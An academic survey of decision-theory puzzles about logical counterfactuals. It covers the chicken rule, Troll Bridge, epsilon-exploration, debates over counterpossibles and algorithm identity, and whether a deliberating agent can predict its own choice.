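### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov suggested a more direct way to prevent spurious proofs, which Slepnev used in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent follows three steps:

1. If the proof system proves that I won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
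3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called the "chicken rule", and using it is called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action, just as the contrarian program does the opposite of what is announced. But if the system proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof. A proof that it won't take both boxes would cause it to take both boxes, which would make the proof false, so no such proof exists.

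This is enough to solve Newcomb's problem. Using only the code of world(), the system proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing pays $42. The two payoffs contradict each other, so the system would have proved that the agent won't one-box. The chicken rule would then make the agent one-box, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So each action has only one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box.

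We have just predicted the agent's choice from its code, which the agent's own proof system can't do. Our argument assumed that the system proves only truths, and the system can't prove this about itself. Outsiders can therefore still predict an agent that follows the chicken rule. The rule only prevents the proof system that the agent relies on from proving what the agent will choose before it chooses.

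In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) examined how far search order can replace the rule. His agents have a halting oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. They go down each list, keep the first provable payoff, and then take the action with the highest kept payoff. He proved that for each action, such an agent keeps either the true payoff or the one at the top of the list, so its choice depends only on those payoffs.

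In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that checks $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill takes the $5, by Benson-Tilsen's theorem. If it checks $0 first for both bills and prefers the $10 bill in a tie, it takes the $10. The outcomes differ because in the first case the agent's proof system can prove that if it proved the agent would take the $5, the agent would find a spurious $0 payoff for the $10 bill before the true $10, and so would take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves that the agent takes the $5. When the agent checks $0 first for both bills, a spurious payoff can't count against the $10 bill in this way.

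No designer could check every universe for such accidents, but Benson-Tilsen proved that only one kind of ordering guarantees the best result in every universe. Every list has to begin with either the highest possible payoff, as in the best-outcome-first search, or an imaginary payoff higher than any real one. The imaginary payoff works like the chicken rule, because an agent that proved it would not take an action would credit that action with the imaginary payoff and choose it. The theorem covers only this simple class of agents.

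Benson-Tilsen is not very happy with the rule, because it makes the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal amount.

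### Uncertainty and random exploration

An agent running on a real machine can never be completely sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This small uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, even if it means the agent is no longer reasoning about something impossible. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. Uncertainty about the hardware can also introduce new mistakes. Suppose the robot at the fork almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects that if it went right, it would be broken and would probably crash. If this is its only reason for going left, its reasoning is faulty, because it knows of no problem with the right-hand corridor.

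*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly criticizes uncertainty as a remedy, arguing that an action's value shouldn't depend on what the agent would learn about itself by taking it.

The usual solution, according to *Threatening to do the impossible*, is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent chooses at random with a small probability, epsilon. An agent that plays the five-and-ten problem a thousand times and explores on 1% of the rounds, picking each bill equally often when it does, will take the $10 about five times by exploration alone and can then see that it doesn't pay $0. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. The agent can prevent such predictions by switching to another action whenever it is too sure what it will do, which resembles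 the chicken rule.

An agent that explores by occasionally acting at random will sometimes pass up a better action, and what it learns can mislead it when others predict its behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read her code and won't hire anyone who would steal. If she steals only in a rare random round, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may forgive it as a one-off, so she learns that stealing is worthwhile, but she would never get the job if stealing were her policy.

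The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes but picks at random on 1% of the rounds, and the predictor runs a copy that makes its random picks independently. The copy one-boxes 0.5% of the time, so the opaque box holds $5,000 on average, whatever the agent does. The agent learns that one-boxing pays about $5,000 and two-boxing about $6,000, so it keeps taking both. If the copy used the same random seed, the agent would learn that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a commenter replying to a similar proposal objects that copies of an agent would need correlated random choices, which is not very realistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

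### The troll under the bridge

An agent that follows the chicken rule or explores at random might still reject a good option because of a proof about itself. Abram Demski describes such a case in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for wading through the stream instead. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets -10. In the logical version, the agent uses Peano arithmetic for its proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an agent that crossed would almost certainly be safe.

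An earlier and more abstract version of the problem, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, uses an agent that takes the risky action only if it can prove that this leads to the best outcome. With the troll's payoffs, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. It must have found a proof that crossing pays 10, because it crosses for no other reason.
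3. Peano arithmetic can retrace that successful search, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
4. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and so that the troll leaves the bridge alone. This means that Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency.
5. Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.
6. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

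All these steps can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so the agent proves that it will lose 10 if it crosses the bridge, and it wades through the stream instead. *Troll Bridge* uses Löb's theorem to reach the same result for an agent that compares the provable payoffs of both actions.

In this version, Demski accepts the agent's decision to stay off the bridge, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, which no action can do.

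When the agent uses probabilities, the decision itself looks wrong. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to anything provable and follows a chicken rule, crossing at once if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and it stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would expect to lose by crossing. It could then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent stays off the bridge.

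The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss, even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001 and crossing safely were still worth 10. An ordinary gambler would accept those terms unless an explosion were almost certain. The agent has proved that the explosion would happen if it crossed, so it doesn't weigh the risk.

Experience doesn't necessarily help either. If the agent explores at random, the troll can count exploration as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge on those rounds. A similar argument then applies to the rounds when the agent isn't exploring. Demski reports that a learning agent that gradually takes new proofs into account might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on every round, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. A simpler learner that never reasons about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough.

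Some details of these arguments depend on what the agent does by default, for instance in a tie. Demski replies that if the default changes, one can adjust the troll to match. It is harder to say whether the agent's reasoning is bad. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* restates it in a way that seems sane: if I crossed, I would have proved my own logic consistent, which would mean it isn't, so I had better not cross.

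Demski isn't sure that this reasoning is pathological, but he compares it to choosing a move in chess. To judge whether a move is bad, a player has to work out what would happen after it. She shouldn't start by assuming that she would have to be insane to play it and would therefore play terribly afterward. If she does, she might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because she always avoids it.

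He also compares the agent to a person who follows EDT and gives up harmless smoking because smoking would be evidence of a lesion. The agent treats crossing as evidence of a fault in its own logic, and refuses to cross because of what the fault would cause. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the error in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its search must have found a proof". The search causes the action, so this step reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. In Salamon's causal diagrams, setting the action cuts the arrows that lead into it, so the question of why the agent crossed doesn't arise. But logical implication can run from effects to causes as well as from causes to effects, and the post concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent of cutting the arrows.

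Demski calls the result a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule can be misled by the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which he thinks are much more common than trolls, but an agent with the rule can prove that a safe bridge would explode. Solving this might require a full account of what would follow if a program returned something other than what it does return, which presupposes that such conditionals have right answers. Or the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents that reason logically will remain vulnerable to it.

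## Is there a fact about what would have followed from the action not taken?

Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, as in the five-and-ten problem, and this is all its code:

```
def five():
    return 5
```

The program five() takes the $5. Most people would say that if it had returned 10, it would have got $10, and would reject the claim that it would have got nothing. But five() can't return 10, so both claims assume something impossible. Claims about what would follow if a program had an output it provably doesn't have are called logical counterfactuals. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether anything makes some of them right and others wrong.

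There is an undisputed fact about what a program would do with a different input. To find out where planner() would send the robot if the left-hand corridor were crowded, we can run it on a map that shows the crowd. It is harder to say what would have followed if the output had been different but the code and input had stayed the same.

### Impossible suppositions in mathematics

Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives a pair of sentences with the same structure: "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "If whales were fish, they would behave just as they do." On the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in every sufficiently similar possible world where A is true. If whales are mammals by nature, no possible world contains whales that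 are fish, so no world can make either sentence false. Both are therefore true, although they seem to conflict, and so are both sentences about five().

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that this can't be right, because a branch of mathematics depends on telling such sentences apart. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case of it correctly. The halting problem is one example. Another is the validity problem, which asks whether a given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid. A third is arithmetical truth, the problem of telling which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny compares two conditionals:

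- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

Mathematicians accept that if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide halting, but they reject the corresponding claim about arithmetical truth. To show why, they imagine a computer connected to a device that holds the correct answer to every validity question. Some program on this computer can use those answers to work out whether any given program halts, but no program on it can use them to work out whether any given arithmetical statement is true.

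Yet both conditionals start from an impossibility. Jenny argues that algorithms are abstract objects, so if there isn't one for the validity problem, there couldn't have been. A deity might know which sentences are valid, but it couldn't find out by following an algorithm that doesn't exist. If all such conditionals were true, every undecidable problem would be "reducible" to every other, and the theory of relative computability would have nothing to study except the line between decidable and undecidable. Jenny thinks philosophers should give up their theory of conditionals rather than conclude that an established science has no subject.

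A defender of the standard theory could reply that the result about the machine with the extra port is an ordinary theorem, and that talk of what "would" be decidable is only a way to introduce it. Jenny answers that such rewordings change what the mathematicians think they are studying.

Even if he is right, his example only partly helps with programs. His conditionals have clear answers because the mathematics determines what to replace and what to keep fixed. We can try the same with five() by replacing its output in the code of universe() with 10, and the universe then pays $10. But if the universe also contains a renamed copy of five() or a predictor, we need a rule for which outputs to replace. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory relies on such a rule, call finding one an open problem.

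The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that a good rule exists. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he ends up with a world that has no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value. If we evaluated five() in this way, returning 10 would not lead to $10 or to anything else we recognise. Demski, commenting on the critique, agrees that the difficulty is serious but thinks other theories face it too. If physics is entirely mathematical, a causal decision theorist who asks what would have happened after a different act is also asking about a mathematical impossibility. Causal decision theorists usually take the causal structure of a problem as given, and he thinks they need to explain it too.

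### Getting by with material conditionals

Someone who accepts that all logical counterfactuals are trivially true can add that agents don't need them. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, reads "if I take action *a*, the outcome will be *x*" as "either I don't take action *a*, or the outcome will be *x*". This is the conditional of classical logic, which is vacuously true whenever the agent doesn't take action *a*.

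In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel. The right-hand tap has a "c" on it and the left-hand tap has no label. Bob takes "c" to mean cold. He is in Italy, where it stands for *caldo*, hot. There are four possible worlds:

| World | Plumbing | Bob turns on | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | left cold, right hot | left | cold |
| β | left hot, right cold | left | hot |
| γ | left hot, right cold | right | cold |
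| δ | left cold, right hot | right | hot |

Bob considers only β and γ possible. "If I turn on the left tap, I'll get hot water" is true in both, so he believes it. "If I turn on the right tap, I'll get hot water" is vacuously true in β, where he doesn't touch the right tap, but false in γ, so he doesn't believe it. The vacuous truth therefore does no harm. Bob turns on the left tap and gets cold water, but his choice is rational given what he believes.

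This assumes that for every available action, the agent considers at least one world possible where it takes that action. Bonanno calls this assumption crucial. If Bob were sure that he would turn on the left tap, only β would remain possible for him, and he would believe both that he gets hot water if he turns on the right tap and that he gets cold water if he does. Anyone who has read the code of five() is in the same position. Someone who hasn't read it can believe that the program will get $10 if it returns 10 without also believing that it will get nothing if it returns 10. A reader of the code therefore can't use a material conditional to say that the program chose badly. Bonanno restricts his claim to deliberation, and treats "if I had left the office at 4, I would not have been stuck in traffic" as a different kind of conditional.

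The table also contains information that the conditionals didn't supply. Bonanno's model includes a function that gives the outcome for each combination of plumbing and action, and one of his reviewers pointed out that such a table can be read as a list of counterfactuals. With taps, the plumbing determines what goes in each row. In Newcomb's problem, whoever builds the model has to decide whether the agent should take seriously a world in which it takes both boxes and finds the million. Decision theorists disagree about this, and material conditionals are compatible with either answer.

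### Constructions without a fact behind them

There may be no such fact. Jessica Taylor describes this position, called "counterfactual nonrealism", in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. On this view, an agent takes certain actions and makes certain observations, and there is no further fact about what would have happened otherwise. While the agent is choosing, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals to compare its options. Once it knows its choice, the conditionals about the other options become vacuous. For example, "if five() returns 10, it gets $10" is useful only to someone who doesn't yet know the output.

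Taylor held this view until shortly before she wrote the post. Her main complaint is that the view makes it hard for one agent to judge another. If you know more about me than I do, you can already rule out some of the options I am weighing, and we will disagree about which conditionals are informative. A commenter replied that the party who knows more is more right, but knowing more doesn't help the reader of five() explain what was wrong with returning 5.

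Other nonrealists put more weight on usefulness. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) tries to give logical counterfactuals a philosophical foundation. Leong recommends, as one method, erasing information from our description of the situation until several consistent possibilities remain. If we forget the line "return 5" but remember the rule by which universe() pays, both outputs are possible again, and returning 10 leads to $10. In the discussion of Taylor's post, he calls counterfactuals a tool. He says it makes no sense to ask what mathematics would be like if 1 + 1 were 3, though we can do something similar by constructing a logic that tolerates contradictions. He also suspects that social convention partly determines which counterfactuals count as valid.

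Taylor answers that every word's meaning depends partly on convention, and that the important question is whether the convention gives the sentence truth conditions. If we all agreed to evaluate such sentences by plugging the new output into universe(), then "returning 10 would have paid $10" would be true by that standard, and we would be realists about it.

Demski takes a position between the two. Replying to MacAskill, he compares logical counterfactuals to Bayesian probabilities, which belong to a reasoner and are not facts to be discovered. Bayesian probabilities still have to be coherent, and one could require something similar of counterfactuals. For instance, if we suppose that a program does what it really does, we should conclude that what really happens would happen. That requirement settles what follows if five() returns 5, but it allows any answer about what would follow if five()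 returned 10.

In the discussion of Taylor's post, Demski also suggests treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, an idea he associates with the philosopher Alan Hájek. Someone certain that five() won't return 10 could then still be confident that returning 10 would get it $10, because the conditional probability wouldn't require dividing zero by zero. Demski claims that an agent with such beliefs could avoid both the five-and-ten mistake and the trap of the troll under the bridge. He doesn't give a proof there, and treating conditional probability as basic doesn't by itself stop someone from being equally confident that returning 10 would pay nothing.

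### Different code instead of a different output

Taylor now prefers a view she calls "policy-dependent source code". She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is "A", takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Code A returns X, so a robot that took Y would have had some other code, B, and would have read "B" when it looked at its code. This story contains no contradiction. In the case of the two bills, this view replaces five() with a program whose code is "return 10". Such a program can exist, and it gets $10.

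An agent that reasons like this can know exactly what its actual code returns and still compare its options, because it pairs each option with its own code. Taylor therefore thinks the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. But she gives up the assumption that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has done so far. The code the robot reads depends on what the robot will do after reading it, much as the contents of Drescher's transparent box depend on what the agent would do on seeing the money.

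Demski objects that this only moves the contradiction further back, because different code would not fit the history of how the programmers came to write what they did. Taylor accepts this and traces the change back through that history. The robot should expect to learn that the programmers wrote B, and that something led them to do so. She thinks the chain eventually ends in different laws of physics, initial conditions or random events, or in a different position of the agent within the world.

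The answer can depend on how much of the past we change along with the action. Suppose the $10 bill is a worthless forgery, and the programmer wrote "return 5" because she knew this. If we change only the number in the code to 10, the program takes the forgery and gets nothing. If we also change her reason for writing it, she would have written "return 10" because the bill was genuine, and the program gets $10. The second version has a more plausible history, but it is a bad guide to choosing between the actual bills.

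Demski has a similar worry about agents that learn. Suppose an agent has gone left many times and has always received 10, the better payoff. To consider going right, it has to imagine code that would go right despite all this experience, and a world that produced such code might be very unlike ours. If rewards vary widely across those worlds, perhaps one in ten offers far more than the real world can. After considering about ten different exceptions to its habit, the agent will probably have found such a world, and it will go right in order to be like the agent there. Demski thinks it might never learn to go left more than 90% of the time, though he admits he is guessing at how it would reason.

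Taylor replies that the alternative is stranger, because we would have to imagine that a program built to get the most money calculates correctly and still goes right when left pays more. She finds it easier to believe that a program that goes right has a different goal or doesn't maximise anything. She grants that her view resembles evidential decision theory, because both treat the sort of agent you are as a consequence of what you do. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his example.

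There is also more than one program that returns 10. The replacement for five() might be "return 10", a search for the most valuable bill, or five() with an exception for today. With two bills and no predictor, all three get $10. If somebody reads the code before deciding what to offer, the programs may get different amounts. One commenter recommends the smallest change, a program that behaves like five() except in the present situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her view, but notes that a program with a special case inserted may look "stupid", and a troll could punish it for that. She claims that her theory, though unfinished, could be finished, whereas a theory of logical counterfactuals has to describe worlds that contradict themselves.

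### Which other processes would change too?

Functional decision theory requires an account of what else would return 10 if `five()` did. Levinstein and Soares treat all instances of the agent's function as varying together, so they need a way to tell what counts as an instance.

Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme views of when two programs are the same algorithm. At one extreme, they are the same algorithm only if they are the same program. If five() had returned 10, a copy with a different name would then still have returned 5, and an agent could ignore any predictor that had translated its code into another language. At the other extreme, two programs are the same algorithm if they always give the same output. But a program that counts the sides of a pentagon also returns 5, so if five() had returned 10, pentagons would have had ten sides. Yanofsky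 looks for a definition in between and admits that where to draw the line is "really a subjective decision".

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition of "the same algorithm" matches what people mean by it. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 20 and 6, the usual modern version divides 20 by 6, keeps the remainder 2, finds that 2 divides 6, and stops. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, reducing 20 to 14, 8 and then 2 before it starts subtracting from the 6. A child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only Euclid's version, yet mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm".

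Whether two programs are the same algorithm also depends on why one is asking. A programmer short of memory may count them as different, while a mathematician interested in the idea behind them may not. Small changes can also add up. Quicksort sorts a list by first choosing an element to divide it, and one variant uses the median of three elements. Using five instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but if we keep increasing the number until it covers the whole list, choosing the dividing element becomes practically as hard as sorting.

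A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, based on the chains of changes that turn one into the other without altering what they compute. A distance fits the quicksort example better, but a decision theorist would still have to say how close a predictor's program must be to the agent's. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change in the predictor should change the right choice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such abrupt changes, since a tiny change can reverse the recommendation when one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1.

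Proof search suggests another test, which counts two programs as linked if we can prove that they agree without working out either output. Slepnev's agent needs only a proof that agent2() and agent() return the same value, and it can find one without knowing the value. The proof that five() agrees with the pentagon program, by contrast, calculates that both return 5. The test doesn't help with five() itself, because anyone can read off its output, but it might work for an agent that has to deliberate.

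MacAskill also argues that a machine's physical makeup doesn't determine which algorithm it runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the foreign sign means "negative", the second calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same one. He thinks there is no deeper fact about whether the algorithms are the same. Whether a predictor has run your algorithm would then depend on how we choose to read its symbols, and FDT would recommend taking one box on one reading and two on another.

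The test based on proofs handles the calculators fairly well. Anyone who understands both can prove that the second always displays the first one's answer with the sign reversed, so it doesn't matter whether we call the algorithms the same. But the proof concerns two programs, and MacAskill argues that we have to interpret a physical object before we can say which program it runs. He adds that on most accounts of physical computation, a single process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the steps of an agent's decision, supposing a different decision would mean supposing a different economy too. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out.

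There is a practical answer for computers. Schweizer observes that people design and build hardware to follow particular algorithms, and that we can't do without the sense in which such hardware really computes. This answer applies to a predictor that runs a copy of an AI's code on another computer. It is less useful when the predictor studies a human brain, which nobody built to a specification.

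Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He thinks FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the usual argument for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. Demski isn't sure that one-boxing is right here, and he thinks there could be a partial link between the agent's choice and the forecast. If you two-box because of a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots heard as children, then supposing that you one-box may mean supposing that they do too. That might or might not be enough to change the forecast.

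Demski accepts that FDT needs facts about which computations are going on, but he thinks he needs such facts anyway, for other reasons. In his view, whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, not on what the brain is made of. Someone who denies that there are facts about computation would have to explain suffering some other way.

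## Can an agent deliberate if it can predict its own choice?

Several methods for comparing options fail when an agent already knows which option it will take. Some philosophers go further and argue that an agent shouldn't even have a degree of belief about what it is about to choose. Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction" and defended it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Wolfgang Spohn had argued for much the same conclusion in 1977.

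In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the thesis that it does. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of its options, and the strong thesis is that it assigns them no probability at all. Both concern only the agent's current options, and Levi allows an agent to predict its own later choices. Levi also adjusts the weak thesis to require that the agent treat every option as a serious possibility, because something with probability 0 can still be possible. For instance, an endless series of fair coin tosses might never settle at 50% heads.

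### Bets on one's own choice

Decision theorists often measure beliefs by the bets people would accept. If a ticket pays $2 when it rains and you would pay at most 90 cents for it, your probability of rain is 0.9/2, or 45%. Levi and Spohn argue that this method fails when the bet is about your own choice.

Suppose act A is worth 10 to an agent and act B is worth 9. Someone offers the agent a bet that costs 0.2 and pays 2 if the agent does B. It now has four options:

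| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the bet** | 10 | 9 |
| **Take the bet** | 9.8 | 10.8 |

The agent does best by taking the bet and doing B. If the bet were about rain, accepting it would show that the agent thought rain at least 10% likely, because the price is a tenth of the prize. But this agent should accept even if it had been almost certain that it would do A. The bet gives it a reason to do B, so we can't infer from its acceptance how likely it thought B was beforehand.

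The agent gains by betting on B whenever the prize minus the price is more than 1, the difference in value between the two acts. It will pay up to 1 for a bet with a prize of 2, 3 for a prize of 4, and 9 for a prize of 10. If these prices were its probabilities of doing B, it would be 50%, 75% or 90% likely to do B, depending on the prize.

Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. The agent might take the bet, do A anyway and lose 0.2. To rule this out, it would have to be certain of its own rationality. But an agent that is certain of this and can work out which act is rational knows what it will do, which the weak thesis forbids.

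The argument doesn't require certainty. Even if the agent only thinks it would probably follow through, the offer of the bet makes B more likely. But a betting rate should measure a belief that the agent has whether or not anyone offers a bet. The same reasoning applies to a bet on what you will do next year, though, and few people want to say that you can't predict that. Rabinowicz suggests imagining a bet that you forget as soon as you accept it, so that it can't influence the later choice. This doesn't work if you choose the act and the bet at the same moment, because you have no time to forget.

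He therefore concedes that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for its options. But he concludes that betting rates measure belief imperfectly, not that the agent lacks beliefs about what it will choose. This seems right for a program. If planner() kept an estimate of its own output in memory, we could read the number without offering it a bet.

Rabinowicz also designs an arrangement that could measure such beliefs in principle. The agent commits to either buying or selling a bet on B at a given price, whichever the other party demands. Because it has no idea which that will be, the bet gives it no motive to do or avoid B. Suppose the agent thinks B is 10% likely and the prize is 2. At a price of 0.2, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 0.4, buying loses 0.2 on average, so an agent that guards against the worse case refuses. The only price it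 accepts is 0.2, which is 10% of the prize and so matches its belief. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never this uncertain about what the other party will demand.

### Would a forecast make the choice trivial?

Levi considers a bet that pays 2 if the agent does the better act, A. Doing A is worth 10 without the bet and 12 minus the bet's price with it, so the agent should accept any price below 2. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer an option. The same argument works for any choice, so the only available options would be the rational ones, and a theory of rational choice would never rule out an available option. To avoid this, Levi drops the assumption that the agent assigns probabilities to its own acts.

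Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Similarly, the agent may accept an expensive bet on A as part of the package "bet on A and do A", but not on its own.

Levi answers that the package is itself one of the agent's options, so the agent cannot doubt that A will follow if it chooses the package. If the bet is separate, the agent isn't deliberating about A.

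That seems correct for the choice Levi describes, but it makes the price a poor guide to belief. For the same prize of 2, the agent would pay nearly 2 for a bet on A and nearly 1 for a bet on B. Read as probabilities, these prices would add up to about 150%. Rabinowicz noticed a similar problem when two acts are equally good. The agent would pay as much as the prize for a bet on either act, so it would seem certain of both. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, but replies that in this case only the bet that the agent will do one or the other has a definite price.

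Levi's conclusion is weaker than his slogan suggests. He grants that an agent could assign probabilities to its options without contradicting itself, as long as it doesn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would then be useless.

### What a forecast could be good for

Spohn also argued, more simply, that an agent picks the option it likes best however probable that option is, so the probability doesn't affect the choice. Rabinowicz replies that this shows at most that the probability is unnecessary. If you had good evidence yesterday about what you would choose today, starting to deliberate doesn't refute it.

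He also suggests some uses for an agent's forecast of its own choice. An agent with many options can spend less time on those it is unlikely to choose. The forecast can also explain why some people keep changing their minds. In a standard example, a man knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting for him there. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and therefore that Death will be there, so Damascus looks safer. When he leans towards Damascus, the same reasoning makes Aleppo look safer.

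A forecast can mislead an agent, though, if the agent describes its options carelessly. Schwarz imagines someone who gets a reward for closing her eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them on purpose. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the punishment is worth -10, and there is a 1% chance that she closes them by accident. If she thinks she is 50% likely to close them on purpose, the expected value of closing them is about -9.6. If she becomes 99.9% sure that she won't do it on purpose, closing them would probably be an accident, and its expected value rises to about 8.2. So closing her eyes looks better as she decides more firmly against it. She can avoid this problem by evaluating "close my eyes on purpose" instead, which is worth -10 whatever she predicts.

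Levi argues that the thesis also undermines Newcomb's problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that the agent will very probably take one box *given that* the predictor forecast one-boxing. EDT uses the reverse, the probability of the forecast given the act. To calculate it, the agent must assign a probability to the forecast, which, combined with the predictor's reliability, also gives a probability for its own act. Suppose each forecast is 99% reliable in Levi's sense, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor forecast one-boxing. It must then think it is about 2% likely to take one box, and that the million has only a 50% chance of being there if it does. Levi concludes that an agent in such a problem doesn't face a proper decision.

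Rabinowicz replies that EDT needs no probability for the act if it starts with the probability of each forecast given each act, as in the usual calculation that makes one-boxing worth $990,000. However, he shows that combining these probabilities with those of each act given each forecast can determine the probability of the act. If the predictor is 99% reliable by both measures, the agent has to be exactly 50% confident that it will take one box.

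### What is left of the thesis

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the thesis that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own options while deliberating, because it leaves strange gaps in the agent's beliefs. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses several of his examples. If the thesis is true, you might be 50% confident in the morning that you will order red wine tonight, have no degree of confidence while you read the wine list, and have one again after you order. The gaps also affect beliefs about other people. If your wife will worry if and only if you go on holiday to Iraq, then while you are choosing between Iraq and Italy you can have no probability that she will worry. It also seems odd that onlookers can estimate what you will do when you can't, since you know more about yourself than they do.

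Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% sure, but she hasn't reached a new probability yet. Anyone who takes time to revise a belief has a gap like this. By itself, though, the comparison shows only that agents are slow. A fast enough agent would have no gap, and someone choosing wine, unlike Miss Marple, may have no new evidence.

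Liu and Price's further explanation relies on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by studying your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally consider what there is most reason to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks at breakfast whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order toast today. While you are deciding, the second question just repeats the first. On this account, you know more than onlookers do about what you will choose, and you gain that knowledge by making up your mind.

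A phone could still predict your order from your past breakfasts. Liu and Price accept that if we count you and the phone as a single agent, that agent assigns a probability to its own choice. They prefer to count only the part that takes responsibility for the decision as the agent, which excludes the phone because it just forecasts your order. Similarly, a program could have a separate module that estimates the output of planner() while the rest of the code compares the routes. Whether that program violates the thesis depends largely on whether we count the module as part of the agent.

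In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that the dispute between Levi and James Joyce is also mostly verbal. Joyce says that deliberation requires an agent to predict itself. On his view, a decision includes a belief about what one will decide, and this belief makes itself true. If option A looks better as the agent deliberates, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and it has decided once it is certain. The agent may ignore earlier evidence about what it was likely to do, because the belief supplies its own evidence. Levi doesn't deny that agents form intentions, but he doesn't call them predictions because he reserves that word for beliefs based on ordinary evidence.

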